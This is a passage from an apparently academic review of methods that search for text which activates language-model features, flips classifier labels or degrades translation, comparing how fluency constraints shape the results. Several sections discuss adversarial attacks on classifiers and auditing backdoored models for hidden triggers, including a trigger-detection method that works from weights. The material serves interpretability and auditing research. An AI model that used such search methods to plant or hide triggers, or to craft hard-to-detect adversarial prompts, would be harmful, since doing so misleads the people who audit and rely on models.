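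Cardoso and colleagues tested such swaps on prompts from earlier GCG runs. Some of the swaps that raised a feature's activation ranked near the bottom by gradient, and most of these inserted punctuation or formatting tokens. The model's predictions can therefore supply useful candidates that a gradient shortlist would omit. However, an ordinary language model predicts each token only from the words before it, so a sampled token may clash with what follows.

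A masked language model such as BERT or RoBERTa predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. CLARE replaces a token with a mask and uses RoBERTa to predict candidates for that position. It keeps the candidates whose probability exceeds a set minimum and that leave the sentence similar enough to the original. Of these, it chooses the one that most reduces the classifier's probability for the correct label. It can also insert a mask between two tokens, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend", or replace two tokens with one mask.

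The probability minimum guarantees that each new token fits the original sentence, which RoBERTa used to predict it. CLARE chooses the edits for all positions from that sentence and then applies them one after another, so two edits that are natural separately can still clash.

A word that fits the gap may not preserve the meaning either. In "I like the ___", "dog" fits as well as "cat". BERT-Attack therefore leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts alternatives, which favours words of similar meaning. It still needs a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.

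### Building text from left to right

Beam search avoids clashes with later words by writing the text in order. It keeps a set of partial strings, called the beam, extends each with several tokens sampled from the model's next-token predictions, and keeps the extensions with the highest target scores. Cardoso and colleagues tested one such method, BEAST, on features. It kept 128 strings and tried 32 extensions of each, so it compared 4,096 candidates for every new token. BEAST needs no gradients, and the same model run that scores a string also predicts its next token.

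Each token is a plausible continuation of the text before it, but this doesn't guarantee a low perplexity for the whole text. If the search keeps choosing high-scoring tokens with a probability of 0.002, the perplexity is 500. The search also can't change earlier tokens. This was a serious problem for Cardoso and colleagues because they measured activation at the last token. For a feature that responds only to "foo", the search would have to add another "foo" at each step to keep its score, although a better context before a single "foo" might activate the feature more strongly. Their own method, ADAPT, therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the text during its beam search.

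Across 486 features, GCG found the stronger activation in 56.4% of its comparisons with BEAST. GCG did better in the model's early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. Restricting the search to the model's own continuations reduced activation surprisingly little overall, though the two methods often failed on different features.

### Removing tokens from the vocabulary

Vocabulary pruning prevents the search from using certain tokens. It needs no additional model runs, but it restricts only which tokens can appear, not how they are combined. Melamed and colleagues kept only tokens that occur in English text and found that a list of such tokens need not form a sentence.

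Kalikman and colleagues compared two levels of vocabulary pruning in their search for sentences that are hard to translate. One version could use only 9,865 tokens, each a complete English word. The other began with 25,329 tokens that occur in English words, including fragments, and produced non-words such as "banad" and "frontd". A further search for low perplexity alone then removed these non-words.

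The whole-word version had an average perplexity of 225, against 69 for the version that started with fragments. Yet people rated the whole-word version's sentences as more grammatical, giving them 2.9 out of 5 compared with 2.4. The original sentences scored 4.0. The difference between the two versions is uncertain because it is based on 25 sentences for each, and the whole-word version replaced only one to three words. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that a search for low perplexity can produce text that readers don't find natural.

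Whole-word pruning also limits which words the search can edit. Kalikman and colleagues' version can only exchange one whole-word token for another, so it never changes a word that the tokeniser splits into several tokens. This restriction avoids a problem that most of the other methods have.

### A word made of two tokens

Thompson and colleagues say that multi-token words are particularly difficult for searches that change one token at a time. In an example with invented numbers, a feature responds to giraffes and the current text is "The keeper fed the zebra by the gate." The tokeniser splits "zebra" into "ze" and "bra", and "giraffe" into "gir" and "affe", so the text has ten tokens including the full stop. The fluency weight λ is 1.

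| Animal in the text | Target score f | Cross-entropy H | Perplexity | L = f − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 1.0 | 4.0 | 55 | −3.0 |
| girbra | 1.0 | 5.4 | 221 | −4.4 |
| zeaffe | 1.0 | 5.3 | 200 | −4.3 |
| giraffe | 6.0 | 3.9 | 49 | 2.1 |

"Giraffe" is better than "zebra" on both measures, but reaching it takes two swaps, and either one alone produces a non-word such as "girbra". That first swap leaves the target score unchanged and raises the cross-entropy, so it lowers L at every positive fluency weight. A search that keeps the best candidate will therefore choose almost any harmless change elsewhere, such as replacing "by" with "near", and stay with "zebra".

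A perplexity limit of 150 would reject both intermediate strings. A limit of 300 would admit them without penalty, but they would still score no better than the original, so the search would not favour them. A masked model that fills one gap at a time makes the problem worse, because with either "ze" or "bra" still in place, it will almost certainly predict the other.

One way out is to accept a temporary loss, which Zhou and Ou's sampler does by sometimes accepting a less probable prompt. In the example, "girbra" adds 14 nats in total. If the swap were equally likely in both directions, the sampler would accept it with a probability of exp(−14), or about one in 1.2 million, at the normal temperature, and exp(−14/5), or about 6%, at a temperature of 5.

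Changing both tokens together avoids the loss if the changes match. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so choosing pairs at random is useless. A language model that writes the word from left to right might give "gir" a probability of 1% after "The keeper fed the", and "affe" a probability of 99% after "gir". It would then propose "giraffe" about once in 100 attempts. When Zhou and Ou changed all positions at once without coordinating the replacements, the sampler rejected most proposals, so they went back to changing one position at a time.

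When a word has several tokens, BERT-Attack takes BERT's K best predictions for each token, forms every combination and ranks them by perplexity. With K = 50, a two-token word has 2,500 combinations and a three-token word has 125,000. The replacement must have as many tokens as the original. But CLARE's merge operation can replace two tokens with one, so it could exchange a two-token "zebra" for a single-token "lion".

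Single swaps can sometimes transform a whole sentence. Kalikman and colleagues' perplexity search turned a line about a "sensitive shopping duo" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." But that search kept 50 sentences at a time and optimised only perplexity, so it could end on any fluent sentence and didn't have to reach one particular word.

### ContextBench's two operators

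Graham and colleagues built two versions of EPO to make coordinated changes of this kind. Both use ordinary gradient-guided swaps for most steps and periodically have another model rewrite the candidates.

In EPO-Assist, that model is GPT-4o. Every 50 steps, it receives the current candidates, ranked by activation if the target is a feature. Its instructions are to look for common patterns and write new examples, including grammatical paraphrases of the best candidates and texts that test different guesses about what activates the feature. GPT-4o doesn't receive a description of the feature, so it has to infer the pattern from the candidates. The new texts then return to the search for further swaps. If the candidates contained "girbra" and several words about zoos, GPT-4o could write "giraffe" in a single rewrite.

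This works better when the rewriting model preserves what the search has found. In the story task, Graham and colleagues also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It wrote more predictable text, with an average cross-entropy of 5.38 nats compared with 8.46 for GPT-4o, but the average improvement in the target score fell from 2.18 to 1.71. GPT-4o-mini mainly made the text more fluent, while GPT-4o stayed closer to the candidates it received.

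EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to predict masked tokens from the words on both sides, with a random share of the tokens masked. LLaDA generates text by starting with masks and filling them in over several steps. Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting measures how strongly each token of a prompt activates the feature and freezes the top 25%. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some sentence structure, and LLaDA regenerates the rest. A 36-token prompt would keep the nine tokens with the highest activations and about seven others, leaving about 20 for LLaDA to replace. The method needs an activation for every token, so Graham and colleagues couldn't use it for the stories, where the target is the model's next word.

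Freezing a token can preserve half of an unwanted word. If "bra" is frozen, LLaDA will probably restore "ze" before it. Even with both gaps open, a diffusion model can combine halves of different words, a mistake that coordinating the choices should prevent. *Large Language Diffusion Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced LLaDA, describes a model that predicts all masked tokens simultaneously at each step. If "ze" and "gir" are equally likely in one gap, and "bra" and "affe" in the next, independent choices produce a non-word such as "zeaffe" half the time.

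*Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that diffusion language models break multi-token words when they fill several gaps in one step. In an example from *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a model combines "San Diego" and "New York" into "San York", but the same model produces a valid name when it fills the gaps one at a time. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that more accurate probabilities for each gap wouldn't solve the problem, because the error comes from choosing dependent tokens independently.

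LLaDA's training may also have hurt its performance. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, found that diffusion models fill gaps in prompts poorly when their fine-tuning masks only the responses, as it did for the version of LLaDA that Graham and colleagues used. Masking both prompts and responses fixed this, so a model fine-tuned that way, or a stronger successor such as the one in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), might do better.

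Both operators reached higher activations than plain EPO on most of the features tested, and took little extra time. Graham and colleagues report that 150 steps of EPO take about 158 seconds, while ten calls to LLaDA add about 6 seconds and three calls to GPT-4o add about 20. But neither operator guarantees fluent output. Between rewrites, the search can again raise the score by making the text less fluent, and only EPO's penalty limits this.

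### When the cause is an unusual string

A model that proposes likely text will rarely propose a misspelling, even if the feature responds to it. Thompson and colleagues' neuron for "example" also responds to "exmaple" and "Exsample". A search limited to probable tokens would find "example" and could suggest that the neuron requires the correct spelling. Whole-word pruning would exclude both misspellings.

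A penalty or limit on average cross-entropy is less strict than a test on each token, because one odd token has little effect on the average. One of Thompson and colleagues' prompts ends in "Exsample" and has a cross-entropy of 3.89 nats, which is normal for its length. Per-token tests can therefore reject useful prompts that a rule for the whole string would allow. Combining gradient-guided swaps with the model's predictions, as ADAPT does, reduces this risk, because an improbable token can still enter through the gradient's shortlist.

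Hidden triggers are a harder case, because someone may have chosen them to be improbable. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French after a specific sequence of nine Latin tokens. If a proposal model gave each of those tokens a probability of 1%, it would generate the whole sequence once in 10^18 attempts on average. The search could do much better only if a partial match raised the target score.

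A search can also miss a trigger for reasons unrelated to fluency. ContextBench includes a model with the password "blooming flower", a natural phrase that neither EPO nor unregularised GCG recovered. Graham and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of any reward until the complete phrase appears. Neither loosening nor tightening the fluency constraint would solve that problem.

An auditor can also look for the trigger in the model's weights instead of searching for a text that produces the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses a suspect model's early layers to score all 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary. In one example, the highest-scoring token was "ledger", one of the four pieces of the real trigger, and an auditor could then try likely completions of it. The method doesn't require the trigger to be fluent, but it discards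 punctuation and short fragments before choosing its answer, so it would miss a trigger made only of those.

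## Edits that change a classifier's verdict

A counterfactual edit must flip the classifier's output, change little of the text and read fluently. Edits should also vary, so that repeated runs or different texts don't all yield the same few words. A search can easily meet one of these requirements by neglecting the others.

### Four requirements on one film review

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) discusses a film review that praises the cast's "outstanding acting abilities", calls the film "fun" and ends with the rating 7/10. The paper's sentiment classifier labelled the review positive, but changing only the rating, to 4/10, turned the label negative.

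This edit changes one of the review's 105 words, and "4/10" is as ordinary an ending as "7/10", so the review's perplexity would barely change. But the review now contradicts itself, because it still contains "impressed", "outstanding" and "fun". Replacing those words too would make the review consistently negative, but it would also make the edit larger and hide the fact that changing the rating alone was enough to change the verdict. Finding varied edits also conflicts with keeping them small. Ending the review with "3/10" would repeat the same explanation, while an edit that left the rating alone would probably have to change more words.

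McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, state the task as a search for the edited text x′ that is closest to the original x:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = y′

Here C(x′) is the classifier's label for the edited text, y′ is the desired label, and d is the distance between the two texts. Ross and colleagues measure d as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. The new rating therefore has a distance of 1/105, or about 0.01. A made-up word adds as much distance as a real one, and the objective does not reward variety. Fluency and variety must come from an added constraint or from the method that proposes the edits.

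### Counterfactuals, adversarial examples and non-words

An adversarial example must leave the correct label unchanged, so methods for finding one include rules meant to preserve meaning, such as a minimum similarity to the original or a ban on changing a word's part of speech. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, removed these rules from several attacks to turn them into counterfactual methods. One attack, BAE, tries to flip a classifier's label by masking words and using BERT to generate replacements. Removing the rules reduced its failure rate against a RoBERTa classifier on short film reviews from 69.4% to 16.6%.

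A counterfactual edit can even correct a model's mistake. In a reading test, Ross and colleagues' model wrongly answered that a man called Mark had gone up in his friend's small plane twice. Mark had joked about "two trips", meaning his first and his last. MiCE, their editing method, changed the joke so that he thanks his friend for the "tricks", and the model then correctly answered that he had gone up only once. The edit suggests that the model had taken the joke literally. An adversarial search would skip this case because the model's original answer was already wrong.

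An unnatural edit may flip a label for reasons that never arise in real text. In one of Pope and Fern's examples, a review calls a film "fantastic" twice and also "underrated". Their method changed "this underrated movie" to "thisecrated movie", and the label became negative. Perhaps the classifier had relied on the word "underrated", or perhaps it reacted badly to the fragment "ecrated", which resembles the end of "desecrated". Only the first explanation would help us understand how it classifies ordinary reviews, and we can't tell from this edit which one is right. Replacing "underrated" with "recent" would be a better test.

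Some non-words are easier to interpret. The same method changed "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series" and, in the same edit, "wonderful" to "dreadful". Pope and Fern suspect that the method garbles such phrases because it can't delete words. If so, "lovedoo" shows that "loved" mattered, but deleting the phrase would have shown the same thing in readable text.

### MiCE: masking, infilling and binary search

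MiCE first selects the words to edit, then generates replacements. Its editor is T5, a Google language model trained to fill gaps in text. To prepare it, Ross and colleagues compute the gradient of the classifier's output for a text's label with respect to each token's embedding. They sum the absolute values for each token and mask the tokens with the largest totals, between 20% and 55% of the text. They then put the label in front of the remaining text and train T5 to restore the masked words. T5 thereby learns to associate each label with the kind of words that affect this classifier.

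To edit a positive review, MiCE masks the most influential tokens, places "negative" at the front and has T5 fill the gaps 15 times. A binary search sets how much to mask, up to 55%. It might begin at 27.5%. If one of the 15 versions flips the label, the search tries 13.75%, and if none does, it tries 41.25%. The search takes four steps, each halving the remaining range. If the label still hasn't flipped, MiCE starts another round from the three most promising versions, up to three rounds in total. This doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit, because every step relies on random samples and T5 may rewrite words that could have stayed.

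On film reviews, MiCE flipped every label and changed 17.3% of the words on average. It flipped 99.2% of labels for newsgroup topics, changing 26.1% of the words, and 91.5% of answers in the reading test, changing 33.1%. To measure fluency, Ross and colleagues masked each token in turn and had T5 predict it. They divided the average loss for the edited text by the average loss for the original, so a ratio of 1 means the two texts are equally predictable. The ratio was 0.97 or 0.98 on all three tasks.

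MiCE's search doesn't reward fluency, and its edits are fluent because T5 writes them. The quality of the editor mainly affected how many words it had to change. Without the special training, T5 still flipped 99.5% of the film labels, but it changed 36.0% of the words. When it was trained on randomly masked words instead of influential ones, it changed 25.7%.

On 76 film reviews, people who rewrote the text to reverse its sentiment changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. Their tasks differed somewhat, since the people had to change the correct label and MiCE only the classifier's. Even so, one review can evidently have several informative counterfactuals, which is why variety matters.

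Repeated edits can also show what a classifier relies on. Among 902 reviews that needed only very small edits, MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would predict when it made a review negative. When it made one positive, it often removed "4/10". This showed that the classifier relied heavily on ratings, and may have ignored the rest of a review that contained one. A requirement for variety should therefore prevent only the repetition that comes from the search, so that repetition caused by the classifier remains visible.

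### CLOSS: latent optimisation and Shapley values

Pope and Fern's method, CLOSS, starts in latent space, which means that it first changes the text's embeddings and not its tokens. It searches for embeddings E′ that minimise

CE(M(E′), y′) + Σⱼ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

The first term is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and the desired label, which falls as that label becomes more likely. The second is the total change in the embeddings, and minimising it keeps most positions close to the original. Rounding the result to the nearest tokens would often lose the effect, so CLOSS passes the altered embeddings through the classifier's own encoder and a layer that predicts a token for each position. It does this after each of 30 optimisation steps, taking one new token per position each time, so every position ends up with 30 candidates that are likely under a language model and influenced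 by the desired label.

CLOSS must then choose which candidates to combine. Some substitutions only work together, as when it turned "Excellent documentary" into "Very pathetic". It therefore estimates each candidate's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for how much one member adds to a group. If L is a set of substitutions and V(L) is how far that set moves the classifier's score towards the desired label, the value of a substitution s is

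SV(s) = average V(L) over sets with s − average V(L) over sets without s

In a review of 80 tokens, with a limit of 15% on changes, CLOSS uses the 12 most influential positions, which gives 360 possible substitutions. It tests random sets of six substitutions, so 300 sets include each one five times on average. If sets that include "dreadful" move the score by 0.30 on average and sets without it move the score by 0.10, the Shapley value of "dreadful" is 0.20. A beam search then adds substitutions with high Shapley values, one at a time, until the label flips.

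Pope and Fern compared CLOSS with two versions of HotFlip, the original and an optimised one, and with BERT-Attack without its meaning-preserving rules. The optimised HotFlip kept 100 candidate texts instead of 10 and spread new edits over different positions. The datasets were IMDB, limited to short film reviews, and QNLI, in which a classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. Each cell gives the failure rate, the share of tokens changed and the perplexity under GPT-2. This perplexity has the same weaknesses as any perplexity score.

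| Dataset and classifier | CLOSS | HotFlip, original settings | HotFlip, optimised | BERT-Attack, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 4.2%, 3.1%, 72 | 37.0%, 6.5%, 145 | 7.1%, 5.1%, 122 | 6.3%, 4.4%, 78 |
| IMDB, BERT | 4.1%, 2.8%, 99 | 22.8%, 5.2%, 140 | 4.5%, 4.2%, 129 | 22.2%, 4.7%, 120 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 5.1%, 3.3%, 92 | 18.8%, 4.7%, 130 | 3.4%, 4.0%, 125 | 6.7%, 4.0%, 87 |
| QNLI, BERT | 3.5%, 3.3%, 143 | 19.1%, 4.4%, 174 | 2.1%, 3.8%, 178 | 4.9%, 3.8%, 156 |

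CLOSS changed the fewest tokens in every case. The optimised HotFlip failed slightly less often on QNLI, but its text had a much higher perplexity, as expected from a search that ignores fluency. BERT-Attack's text had a lower perplexity than CLOSS's only on QNLI with RoBERTa.

The two HotFlip columns show that a better search can improve fluency by itself. With RoBERTa on film reviews, the optimised version reduced the failure rate from 37.0% to 7.1% and the perplexity from 145 to 122, although neither version rewards natural text. The optimised version made fewer changes, so more of the original, fluent review remained. Shapley values helped CLOSS in the same way. When Pope and Fern replaced them with a simpler measure of each position's influence, the share of tokens changed on these reviews rose from 3.1% to 5.7% and the perplexity from 72 to 85. CLOSS needed more computation, running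 the classifier an average of 558 times per review, compared with 305 for the optimised HotFlip.

Readers broadly agreed with the perplexity scores. Eight people ranked the edits to 100 film reviews by grammatical correctness, and the average ranks were 1.54 for CLOSS, 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for the optimised HotFlip. The sample included only reviews on which all three methods had succeeded.

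On QNLI, two edits suggest that the classifier takes a shortcut by relying on words that the question and passage share. One question asked about Luther's last sermon, and the passage gave the date of "his last sermon". Changing "last" to "new" in the question was enough for the classifier to decide that the passage didn't answer it. In another case, CLOSS changed a question about a broadcaster's "commentators" to one about its "agreements", a word that also occurred in the passage, and the classifier decided that the passage did answer it. The second edited question makes little sense, but it is more convincing as evidence because the first edit, which is more natural, points to the same conclusion.

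### Language models that write the whole edit

MiCE and CLOSS are older methods, and their scores come from small models. Later methods ask a large language model to write the edit. McAleese and Keane compared five methods on 1,000 texts each from QNLI and SST-2, which contains short sentences from film reviews. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and their counterfactuals. FIZLE asks GPT-4 Turbo for a counterfactual, and its guided version first asks which words are important. The comparison used a simpler version of CLOSS that didn't optimise embeddings, and let it change up to 30% of the tokens, so its CLOSS results don't match those above.

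| Method | SST-2: labels flipped | Similarity | Median perplexity | QNLI: labels flipped | Similarity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS, simplified | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

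The language models wrote the most predictable text on both datasets. FIZLE also flipped most of the SST-2 labels, but all three language-model methods flipped fewer than half of the QNLI labels. McAleese and Keane suggest that one can't always tell which QNLI tokens matter without the classifier's gradients.

The shortcut that Pope and Fern found may explain why. Removing the date is a sensible way to stop a passage from answering a question about a date. If the classifier mostly checks for shared words, that edit may leave its label unchanged, even though the correct label has changed. GPT-4 Turbo received no feedback from the classifier, so it could not detect this. Such a failure shows that the classifier did not respond to something a reader would consider decisive. Some of Polyjuice's failures have a simpler cause. It often returned a question without a passage, and McAleese and Keane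 had to add the passage back.

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a method in which a language model edits a text and a classifier labels the result. If the label hasn't flipped, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or the language model's own written critique. The process stops as soon as the label flips.

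The table compares FIZLE with iFlip using written critiques. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits for both, and the classifiers were BERT models. For each sentence pair in SNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | FIZLE: labels flipped | Similarity | Perplexity | iFlip: labels flipped | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
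| Film reviews | 92.4% | 0.87 | 35 | 99.6% | 0.90 | 37 |
| News topics | 41.6% | 0.71 | 57 | 90.0% | 0.53 | 64 |
| SNLI, first sentence edited | 40.2% | 0.90 | 42 | 56.6% | 0.82 | 69 |
| SNLI, second sentence edited | 53.4% | 0.93 | 42 | 68.0% | 0.86 | 69 |

iFlip flipped more labels on every task. On news topics and SNLI it also moved further from the original meaning, and perplexity rose on all four tasks. Film reviews were the exception on similarity, probably because a few words of opinion can decide the label.

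Repeated attempts seem to matter more than the content of the feedback. With the smaller model OLMo2-7B, FIZLE flipped 30.8% of the news labels, while iFlip flipped 74.2% without feedback and 73.5% with written critiques. When Wang and colleagues gave the model randomly chosen words and presented them as important, it flipped 79.4% of the news labels. On the first sentences of SNLI, the random words flipped 67.2%, against 66.0% for the best real feedback signal. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally helps, and it did on some tasks, but the larger gain probably came from checking each edit against the classifier and trying again.

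The language model had to stop revising once the classifier's verdict flipped. When it continued, its text often became more fluent, but it made larger edits and sometimes undid the flip. Without a penalty on further changes, a model that rewrites for fluency can drift away from both the original text and the desired label.

Three people also rated edits to ten news articles on a six-point scale. Their overall satisfaction averaged 5.13 for iFlip and 2.93 for FIZLE. The raters agreed closely, but ten articles are too few to show how large iFlip's advantage is in general.

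### Making text harder to translate

Kalikman and colleagues apply the same kind of search to a score instead of a label. The score comes from Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well people would rate its translation. They want test sentences, not explanations, so an edit doesn't have to stay close to the original. For example, the sentence about an odd old man at the market began as a news item about a report by the Iraq Study Group, and it would be useless for explaining Sentinel's score for that item.

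The edited text must stay fluent, because it is easy to make text hard to translate by turning it into nonsense. Kalikman and colleagues measured translation quality with xCOMET, an automatic estimate between 0 and 1. When the open model NLLB translated the original texts into Czech, the average score was 0.89. The optimised versions averaged 0.78 when only whole words were used and 0.73 when the process began with word fragments. Replacing random words with common ones lowered the average further, to 0.60, but the resulting sentences are poor tests because much of the text has no correct translation.

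Across five languages and three translation models, the average fell from 0.93 for the original texts to 0.86 for the whole-word version and 0.82 for the version that began with fragments. Asking a language model to replace two words with harder ones also gave 0.86. The fragment-based version had the same perplexity as the originals, but readers judged it the least likely to appear in real online content. They rated the originals 4.4 out of 5, the language model's edits 4.0, the whole-word version 3.0 and the fragment-based version 2.8. On this evidence, the whole-word search lowered the average no more than a simple request to a language model did, and its text was less plausible.

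Two examples show that a translation error is easier to identify when the edited text is natural. The search produced the phrase "a sorry investment", which is ordinary English for a bad one. NLLB translated this into Spanish as an investment that had at first seemed like a failure, which is clearly wrong. Another edited text, addressed to a customer, read "it was my cable to assist you today". NLLB's Czech version mentioned a telegram, but it is hard to say what a correct translation would have been.

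Kalikman and colleagues also checked whether the search kept inserting the same difficult words. They divided the number of different words in the whole collection by the total number of words, which gave 0.59 for the originals and between 0.60 and 0.61 for the optimised texts, so the search had not narrowed the vocabulary. This ratio measures variety across texts, not whether repeated runs on one text would produce different edits.

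### The constraint and the proposals

Most comparisons between these methods can't isolate the effect of a fluency constraint, because the methods also differ in how they propose edits. CLOSS and HotFlip use different candidates and searches, and FIZLE and iFlip have no explicit fluency constraint. To isolate the effect, an experiment has to keep the proposals and search fixed and change only the reward or limit for natural text.

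Guo and colleagues, in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), did this for one example. Their method, GBDA, adjusts a probability for every token at every position, with penalties for high perplexity and for loss of meaning, and then samples texts from the result. They changed only the fluency weight and left every other setting alone. The original news story was about the European Commission and talks on Turkey's accession to the EU, and GPT-2 classified it as world news. Both edited versions made the classifier choose business news:

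- With the fluency penalty, "European Commission" became "eurozone Union", and the talks were with Barcelona.
- Without it, the text contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

The penalty removed the non-words, but the story still made no sense. The classifier was more confident in the fluent version (100% compared with 77%), though one pair of samples can't show that fluency generally raises confidence. Guo and colleagues report no success rate without the penalty, so their experiment doesn't show how much the penalty lowers it. Even with the penalty, people who saw an original and an edited review side by side picked out the edited one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

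Li, Zhang and colleagues added a perplexity filter to TextFooler, an adversarial attack restricted to synonyms. The filter more than halved the attack's success rate, with the source of synonyms unchanged. The drop may be much smaller for counterfactuals, which can also use antonyms.

MiCE's trained editor, which proposes its edits, made smaller changes than the untrained one and flipped at least as many labels. For CLOSS, Pope and Fern tried leaving out the optimisation of embeddings and taking candidates from an ordinary language model's predictions for the original text. On film reviews with RoBERTa, this lowered perplexity from 72 to 63 but raised the failure rate from 4.2% to 7.3%. The same trade-off appeared with the other classifier and on QNLI.

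The number of candidates affected CLOSS's success rate even more. With 300 candidates per position instead of 30, it failed on only 0.4% of the same reviews. Most of its failures with 30 candidates therefore happened because no combination of those candidates would have succeeded.

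## Prompts that activate a feature or reveal a hidden behaviour

Someone studying an internal feature, or looking for an input that makes a model misbehave, may have only a number to maximise and no natural text to start from, unlike someone editing a film review. The search can then return any string, and a high score alone doesn't show that the string explains the feature or the behaviour.

### The case for fluent prompts

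Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use, harder to detect, more revealing of how a model works, and more representative of other inputs with the same effect. The first claim needs qualifying, because any particular text of twelve tokens is so improbable that hardly any prompt found by a search will appear word for word in real use, however natural it is. But a natural prompt can stand for many similar texts. If a sentence about a badly equipped hiker makes a model predict "injured", other sentences about careless hikers probably will too. Gibberish with the same effect gives little idea of which other texts would work.

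Cardoso and colleagues doubt that this argument carries over to features. A chat model can produce an unwanted reply for many reasons, and requiring natural text helps rule out some of them. A feature is a more specific target, because any string that activates it must contain something it responds to. They think a fluency penalty could still help by keeping the search from getting stuck in gibberish or by making the results easier to interpret.

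Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly may not represent what it usually does. Making the prompts fluent doesn't remove this risk, because a well-formed sentence can be as unrepresentative as a list of fragments.

### Neurons and random directions in Pythia-12B

A fluency limit reduces the highest activation found more for some neurons than for others. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B and listed every prompt on the resulting frontiers. The table gives the highest activation below a perplexity of 100, below a perplexity of about 403 (6 nats, near the top of the normal range for twelve tokens), and without a limit.

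| Layer of the neuron | Perplexity below 100 | Below 6 nats | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 3.93 | 6.71 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 2.54 | 3.41 |
| 12 | 4.95 | 5.11 | 6.78 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.62 |
| 22 | 2.60 | 4.84 | 5.41 |
| 27 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 4.59 |

Under the 6-nat limit, the best prompts kept between 59% and 89% of the highest activation. The stricter limit lowered the layer 17 neuron's activation only a little further, but it left the layer 7 neuron almost inactive.

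These figures are rough, because results vary greatly between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron that responds to "for example", and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts below 5 nats, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. The limit therefore lowered the best result of the 60 runs by only about a sixth, far less than the variation between runs.

At an ordinary level of fluency, around 4 nats, the search also found prompts that activated this neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best natural examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The pattern was clearer at high activations. Many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5, but nearly all those above 5 contained a phrase such as "for example" or its Spanish equivalent, "ejemplo". The strongest prompts for a neuron in layer 3 also activated it more than any example from the dataset,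 but Thompson and colleagues found no common explanation for them. These prompts included words such as "modules", numbered list items and the word "depending".

To test EPO more systematically, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the model's activations at each of seven layers. For every direction they compared three sources of prompts: 1,024 strings of random tokens, the best extracts from 100 million tokens of the Pile, and EPO. Some directions are easier to activate than others, so they rescaled each result:

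z = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is how strongly the prompt activates the direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the random strings. With no limit on perplexity, EPO found the prompts that activated the directions most strongly. When only EPO's prompts below 6 nats were counted, the extracts from the Pile did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. Most of EPO's advantage over natural text on these directions therefore came from unnatural prompts.

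The comparison is a little unfair to EPO, because the limit didn't apply to the extracts, and a few per cent of natural extracts exceed 6 nats. Even matching the extracts is useful, because one run of EPO tests far fewer prompts than a scan of 100 million tokens does. That advantage disappears for someone studying thousands of features, since a single scan can serve all of them.

### ContextBench: only prompts in a fluent range count

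Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find directions that correspond to something meaningful, which a random direction may not. Graham and colleagues selected 205 of these directions, called features, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for ContextBench. The features differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. A prompt's score is the feature's highest activation at any token in the prompt, and a prompt counts only if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9 nats.

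Under these rules, EPO found a stronger prompt than GCG for 92.4% of features. This percentage covers fewer features than the benchmark's size suggests, because it comes from the Gemma model's 102 features, and GCG produced a prompt within the range for only 80 of those. Of GCG's 306 prompts, 124 were within the range, compared with 754 of EPO's 838.

EPO still outperformed GCG when Graham and colleagues counted every prompt, whatever its fluency. EPO's average activation was 3.33 times the highest value recorded for ordinary text, compared with 2.18 times for GCG, so the range's exclusion of GCG's best prompts cannot fully explain the earlier result. EPO also kept a population of eight prompts while GCG worked on one at a time, which gave EPO more chances to find a strong prompt, apart from any benefit of the penalty.

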